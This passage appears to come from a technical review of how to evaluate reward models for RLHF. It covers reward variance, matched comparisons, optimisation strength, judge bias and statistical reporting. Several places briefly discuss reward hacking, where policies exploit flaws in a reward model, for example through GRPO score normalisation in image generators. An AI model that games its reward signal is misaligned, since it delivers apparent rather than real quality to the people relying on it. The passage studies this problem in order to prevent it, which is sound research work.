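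The researchers trained four policies against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Both measures predicted the gain less well when computed on RewardBench 2 than on the training prompts. A brittleness test could make the same distinction by separately counting the reversals that lift a worse response above the policy's average score.

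### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training extremely slow if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores.

Suppose a policy writes a careful answer to each prompt half the time and a careless one the other half. Reward model P always scores the careful answer 0.02 points higher. Reward model Q scores it one point higher on 80 per cent of prompts and one point lower on the rest. At the start of training, the push towards careful answers (the gradient of the average score with respect to their log-odds) is 0.5 × 0.5 × the careful answer's average lead in score.

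| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Average lead of the careful answer | Variance of scores for a prompt | Push towards careful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Q | 80% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 |

The policy learns carefulness 30 times as fast with Q as with P, even though Q is wrong on a fifth of the prompts. A KL penalty also limits how much training with P can change the policy. With β at 0.05, the policy that exactly solves the RLHF objective writes careful answers only 60 per cent of the time. But P is the better choice for best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

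Under the general theorem, the training time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the reward model's scores for the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Reducing v a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum training time ten times as long.

Multiplying all of P's scores by 50 would solve this problem, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The remaining problem is that a reward model can separate texts well in general but not the responses this policy writes. The same reward model can be flat in this sense for one policy and not for another.

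Their main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the reward model ArmoRM's scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain than either alone, at 0.94.

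The negative correlation with accuracy depends heavily on the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to make this point. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because the gains from less accurate reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

Training for invariance could produce a reward model like P. A paraphrase penalty can make a reward model less sensitive to all wording, and a policy's responses to one prompt often differ mainly in wording, so the model may give those responses similar scores. Judging by Razin and colleagues' theorem, this could slow training, but no study appears to have tested that on language models. The 59 per cent win rate for paraphrase regularisation came from best-of-64 selection, where similar scores do no harm.

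Lower variance in the scores isn't always a loss. Suppose real differences in quality and accidental differences in wording each contribute 1 to the variance. Training could halve the total by reducing these contributions to 0.9 and 0.1, which removes mostly noise, or by reducing both to 0.5, which only compresses the scores. A developer can tell these cases apart by comparing the average score gap between better and worse responses from the policy with how much a score typically changes when a response is paraphrased.

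GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which prevents nearly equal scores from slowing training but enlarges accidental differences as much as real ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes reward hacking in image generators to this effect, because common image reward models give nearly equal scores to all images made from one prompt.

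Some evidence from image generation is more encouraging. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths a reward model so that small changes to an image alter its score less, and reports better images after training. This smoothing doesn't necessarily shrink the score differences between distinct images. The evaluation relied mainly on other models' scores and included a study of 17 people, which the paper calls too small to be conclusive.

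### Choosing which reward models to compare

A sound test of robustness compares reward models that are about equally accurate on unedited text but differ in robustness. Otherwise, a developer may attribute a change in output quality to robustness when it came from a difference in accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to policies of different quality, so accuracy alone does not explain policy quality.

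The simplest way to get such a pair is to train both reward models from the same starting model on the same comparisons, add a robustness penalty to one, and adjust the penalty's strength. The starting model should come from the same lineage as the policy, or the effect that Malik and colleagues found could hide any effect of robustness. The developer should measure accuracy on the policy's responses. For a fixed number of labels, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommends collecting more responses per prompt rather than using more prompts. If the two reward models disagree on 20 per cent of pairs of responses, 2,000 pairs are enough to estimate their difference in accuracy to within about 2 percentage points.

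If the robust reward model was trained on extra paraphrases, the developer can also train a third reward model on the same paraphrases as ordinary examples, without the penalty. If the third model does just as well as the robust one, the developer can't conclude that the penalty produced the improvement.

A developer who only needs to choose a reward model to deploy can skip the matching and compare the best version of each. That comparison is fair for this choice, but it doesn't show why one model performed better.

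### Tracing quality as optimisation increases

The developer then needs to measure true quality at several values of n, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and at several KL divergences during reinforcement learning. Robustness might matter only under strong optimisation, so a developer who tests one mild setting could wrongly conclude that it makes no difference. Testing only one extreme setting could make an ordinary reward model look useless when it would have worked well with a smaller n. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, for example, compares reward models in best-of-n selection with 8 candidates, which provides little evidence about how they would compare with 256.

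For reinforcement learning, the developer should report both the peak quality and the quality at fixed divergences. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO setting, which suits a developer who will stop training at the peak. But reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later collapse in quality, and delaying that collapse may be the main benefit of a robust reward model.

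Comparing policies after the same number of training steps can also mislead. A reward model with flat scores moves the policy slowly, so after 1,000 steps the policy may show little reward hacking only because it has hardly changed. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence removes this apparent advantage. The number of steps is still worth reporting, because slow training takes more compute.

Best-of-n is a sensible first test because the same pool of responses can be reused for every reward model and every n. But a developer who plans to use RLHF has to test RLHF separately, or they may end up with a reward model like the three mismatched ones in *RewardBench 2*.

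### Judging the responses

People should judge the responses where possible, or a program should if it can check the answers definitively, because a model used as a judge may share the reward model's errors. This is a concern for the studies by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, because both used ArmoRM's scores as true quality, and ArmoRM strongly favours bold text. The concern is less serious because both teams found similar results with a different proxy for true quality, and Shang and colleagues also did with a GPT judge.

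If a language model must be the judge, it should come from a different family than the reward model and should not have written any of the reward model's training text. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favored outputs from the model they were trained from. A judge related to the reward model might therefore prefer a policy because its outputs resemble the judge's own. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a sample of human verdicts on the same responses can show whether the judge is reliable.

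Clear scoring criteria also help. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two language models agreed only moderately when they scored how much a user would like a reply (a rank correlation of 0.44). Agreement was closer on a concretely defined measure of harm (0.75), but different models did that scoring, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

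The developer should also control for length, which is common practice according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). If a new policy wins 55 per cent of all comparisons but only 50 per cent of those between responses of similar length, the developer shouldn't conclude that the content of its responses improved. The developer should report both figures, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more information.

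### Reporting uncertainty

Training twice with different random seeds gives different reward models and different policies, so each version needs several complete runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the averages of three runs of each version has a standard error of 1.6 points. Having the judge read more prompts doesn't reduce this error. A developer with one run of each version could easily mistake a difference caused by the seeds for an effect of robustness.

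Studies that correlate test scores with outcomes need the same caution, because each reward model is only one data point. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, reports a rank correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2, and concludes that its own scores are more reliable. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, imply a sample of only nine reward models, far too few to show which benchmark predicts better. The paper also measured best-of-n results by similarity to a counsellor's reference reply, which is a weak measure of quality.

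The choice of statistic can make a weak relationship look strong. *Personalized RewardBench* reports an NDCG of 0.92 for its agreement with best-of-n results. NDCG gives most weight to the top of a ranking, and the rank correlation for the same results was 0.26. A competing benchmark with a rank correlation of 0.09 still reached an NDCG of 0.66, so a high NDCG doesn't mean that a benchmark can pick the best reward model.
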